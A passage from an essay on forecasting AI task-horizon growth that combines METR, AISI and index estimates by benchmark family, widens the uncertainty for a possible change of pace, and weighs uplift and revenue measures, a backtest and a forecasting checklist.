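The published intervals suggest a σ of about 0.3 doublings a year. METR's 95% interval for the period since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year, and the interval for the index converts to 2.4 to 3.6. But these intervals leave out some of the larger sources of error. Changing METR's suite moved its figures by 0.6 and 0.8 doublings a year, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 moves it by 1.3, and AISI's cybersecurity figure moved by about 1 in three months. One of the original METR paper's main authors warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the horizons are. The forecaster therefore makes a judgement to double σ to 0.6.

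She also needs an allowance for a change of pace after she makes the forecast. The bend that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 corresponds to a rise from 1.9 to 3.7 doublings a year. If a change of that size happens about once every five years, and is as likely to be a slowdown as a speed-up, its standard deviation is √(0.2 × 1.8²) ≈ 0.8 doublings. She adds this variance to the squared standard error. The table shows how the range depends on her assumptions, with every row centred on 2.85 doublings:

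| Assumptions | Standard error | 90% range if the pace holds | 90% range with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent figures, σ = 0.6 | 0.21 | 2.5 to 3.2 | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Three families, ρ = 0, σ = 0.6 | 0.35 | 2.3 to 3.4 | 1.4 to 4.3 |
| Three families, ρ = 0.4, σ = 0.6 | 0.46 | 2.1 to 3.6 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Three families, ρ = 0.7, σ = 0.6 | 0.54 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Three families, ρ = 0.4, σ = 1 | 0.77 | 1.6 to 4.1 | 1.0 to 4.7 |

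Her main forecast is the third row. Counting the figures as independent would make the range for a steady pace less than half as wide. Once she allows for a change of pace, the choice of ρ matters much less. (A bell curve is only a rough fit here, because the pace either changes a lot or hardly at all. Treating those cases separately widens the range to roughly 1 to 4.7.)

To convert this to hours, she starts from the reported horizon of about 40 hours and multiplies by 2 for each doubling, which gives a central forecast of about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in either direction, so uncertainty about the starting point adds a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The 90% range for November 2027 then runs from about 90 to 960 hours, or from two working weeks to nearly half a year. This range is very wide, but narrowing it would require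 better evidence about either the starting level or the chance of a change.

She might also decide that a speed-up is more likely than a slowdown, mainly because METR's November report on Anthropic put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caveats that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. thezvi acknowledges that public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace.

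If the forecaster puts a 20% chance on the public trend running twice as fast for the whole year, and otherwise expects no change, her average forecast rises from 2.85 doublings to 3.4. Her most likely outcome is still 2.85, so she should report both possibilities along with the average.

### Which new evidence would help most?

Under these assumptions, a seventh reading of METR's chart would add nothing. A fourth family of benchmarks, as accurate as the others and correlated with them at 0.4, would lower the standard error only from 0.77σ to 0.74σ. An equally accurate measure with unrelated errors would lower it to 0.61σ with the best weights. Even if that measure's typical error were twice as large as the others', it would lower the standard error to 0.72σ with a weight of 13%. A rough measure from a different source can therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another good benchmark.

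The AI Futures Project has tried two such measures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had based this forecast on time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would correspond to such a system or how sharply the trend will curve upwards. So they added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

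The simple uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The estimate of today's uplift is the forecast's weakest input. Kokotajlo's value of 2 lies between a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. METR considers its result too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 moves the arrival to September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

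Staff surveys are poor evidence for settling this. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised one such survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Infobae reported that Anthropic employees, in informal polls in October 2026, estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. Constant exaggeration would distort the level more than the growth rate, but exaggeration that increases with enthusiasm for each new model would distort both.

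Records of actual output avoid this problem, but they can mislead if the quality of the output changes. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with it.

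Revenue doesn't depend on opinions or test suites, but it can grow without any gain in capability if a company wins customers from a rival, raises prices or gets more chips to serve existing demand. Revenue growing tenfold a year doubles about 3.3 times in that year, which is close to the estimates for time horizons, but there is no reason for the two to double at the same rate. A forecaster who used METR's chart to fit a conversion between them would bring METR's errors back into the forecast, as the index does.

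Lifland and colleagues found that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar arrival dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would provide, because the forecasts share the same larger model and differ only in how they set one input, the amount of progress needed to reach the Automated Coder. The uplift trend also includes a correction based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it isn't fully independent of the benchmarks.

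Three months later, new evidence challenged the larger model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report on Anthropic implied AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the forecasts didn't clearly fail, but a large surprise was still possible even though the three methods had agreed.

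Records of real tasks would add the most to a forecast of what AI will do at work. Naam estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success inside OpenAI, and tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google. The lengths predicted from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI has published a series covering several months, but Google has so far released figures for only one period, so its growth rate can't be calculated.

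### A backtest

The forecaster can check the family method by applying it to an earlier date with only the figures that existed then. At the end of January 2026, METR's two doubling times averaged 3.5 doublings a year, the index gave 2.9, and AISI's latest estimate of 8 months gave 1.5. The average of the three is 2.6. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours, so the forecast for November 2026 would have been:

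| Method | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 (196 days) | 19 hours |
| Average of three families | 33 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 (89 days) | 93 hours |

The reported figure was about 40 hours. The family average missed by 0.3 doublings, and the two single trends missed by 1.1 and 1.2. But this is only one outcome, the 40 hours come from press reports, and METR changed its tasks in between. The family average did well partly because AISI's estimate was too low and METR's recent trend was too high. The result is a reason to keep using the method, but it can't show whether the 90% range is the right width.

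Fixing the scoring rule in advance also helps, because a forecaster who chooses it after seeing the results can make her record look better or worse. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress in 2025 with their scenario. Averaging by category, the method they preferred, put progress at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

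### A short checklist

1. Write down the target quantity, who will report it and when, and convert every estimate to the same unit.
2. Trace each estimate to its tests, its AI models and any conversion, and group those that share data.
3. Look for corrections and newer versions of the underlying data, and update every estimate that depends on them.
4. Average within each family first, then give the families equal weight unless there is strong evidence that one is better.
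5. State σ, ρ and the allowance for a change of pace as assumptions, and show how the range moves when they change.
6. Backtest the whole procedure on several past dates, using only the data available on each date and a scoring rule chosen beforehand.
7. Publish the forecast with its inputs, so that other people can score it and find out which part was wrong.
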